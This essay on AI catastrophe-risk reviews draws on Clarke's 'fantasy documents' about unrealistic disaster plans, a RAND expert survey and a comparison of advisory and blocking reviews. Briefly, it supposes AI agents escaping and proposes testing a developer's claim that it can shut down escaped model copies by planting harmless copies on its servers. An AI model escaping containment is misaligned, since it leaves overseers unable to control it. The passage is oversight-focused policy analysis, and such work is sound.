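Some critics think talk of extinction distracts governments from harms AI is already causing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts become much less certain over longer periods, and that debating solutions to real problems is more constructive than discussing hypothetical extinction. It does accept that people could use AI to cause mass death.

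Officials' attention is limited. In Britain, for example, Brexit took priority over pandemic planning. A review of remote AI dangers could similarly take specialists away from work on fraud or discrimination, especially if the review had no staff of its own.

But people who worry about present harms wouldn't necessarily be better off without the review. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes how technology companies and investors who oppose regulation play down both present and catastrophic harms, while the camps that worry about each criticise one another. Some precautions also help both camps. For example, if companies had to report incidents, officials might learn about biased decisions as well as escaped AI agents. A review could reduce the conflict by reserving part of its work for dangers that are already causing damage and could grow.

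### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2001) studies plans for nuclear war, reactor accidents and huge oil spills. He calls many of them "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of working but made the organisations that wrote them look in control.

He found his best example in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, describes how the oil industry had accounted for what would happen to 4,000 spilled barrels:

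| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Evaporate or weather away | 400 |
| Skimmers would collect it at sea | 1,000 |
| Disperse in the water | 1,000 |
| Crews would recover it from the shore | 1,500 |
| Remain on the shore until it dispersed naturally | 100 |

The industry thus expected to recover 2,500 barrels, or about 63%. Clarke would count a recovery of 20% as a success, and says nobody had ever achieved even that after a spill on open water. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water to a large spill. Government officials approved the plans without demanding realistic tests.

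A plan like this can be worse than none if it encourages people to take more risk. Suppose an AI emergency plan would reduce the damage from each accident by 5%, but reassured companies so much that they used AI in ways that made accidents 20% more frequent. Expected damage would rise by 14%. In their study of the Shoreham nuclear plant, Clarke and Perrow saw a similar danger in organisations using unrealistic plans to justify increasingly complex systems.

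Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" documents exist mainly to prove that someone in authority has done something. Britain's list of 12 actions from Exercise Alice would have reassured anyone who didn't know that the health department had never assigned them.

The most serious objection to a review that only gives advice is that it could achieve nothing beyond publishing a report. The best protection is to test the report's claims. If a developer said it could shut down every copy of an escaped model within an hour, reviewers could plant harmless copies across the developer's servers without warning the staff, and time the response. They could then publish how many copies the staff missed.

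Reviewers should also say plainly when nobody has a workable response. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations admitted their limits, though he doesn't conclude that planning for the worst is pointless. He thinks experts could have foreseen the BP disaster of 2010 because a 1979 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico had spilled oil for nearly ten months. A good catastrophe review would have made them study the earlier spill.

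### What experts thought would work

RAND asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy which laws and policies might make AI developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The experts rated 11 kinds of measure in three rounds. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, March 2026) presents the results.

The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular companies or people as the least promising measures. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They weren't very optimistic about any of the measures, though, and by the final round had grown more doubtful that most were feasible. They thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest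 starting with steps that don't need the federal government, and recommend legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

The study supports starting with advice and disclosure, but it doesn't show that mandatory measures would fail if a government adopted them. The experts considered whether a measure was feasible as well as desirable, and political obstacles can make even an effective law look unpromising. The panel was also small.

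The answers are also old. The experts gave them in January and February 2025, more than a year before the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. Developments since then partly fit the experts' expectations, because the audits are voluntary and Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law. But few people in early 2025 would have expected this administration to force an American model off the market.

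Voluntary standards also depend on companies being willing to let a rival get ahead. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the much larger panel Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 ranked competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective way to slow development because it would include those unwilling to cooperate, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

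### How much depends on the power to block?

Any review would cost money, take officials' attention from other work and risk giving false reassurance. It would also burden small companies if they had to supply information. Long delays, expensive false alarms and falling behind China are mainly risks of a review that can block a release. The power to block releases could also make false reassurance worse, because customers might assume that officials had approved any model they didn't block.

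The Institute for Progress's five tests for low-regret policies are also useful for comparing the two kinds of review:

| Test | Review that only advises | Review that can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only serious and irreversible harms | Less important, because advice restricts nobody | Needs a short list of dangers in law |
| Barely slows the spread of existing AI | Passes | Fails if officials often withdraw models already in use |
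| Costs little, or helps even if the danger is small | Probably passes | Depends on the length of pauses and the number of false alarms |
| Doesn't put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage | Passes if every developer must supply information | Can treat American developers equally, but foreign ones may escape |
| Unlikely to be misused | Officials could use a favourable report as publicity | Officials could punish one company or protect another |

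A law could reduce the problems in the last column by making each hold expire after 30 days unless officials published evidence for extending it. Developers could continue their research during a hold, and a company that thought officials were punishing it could challenge their reasons in court.
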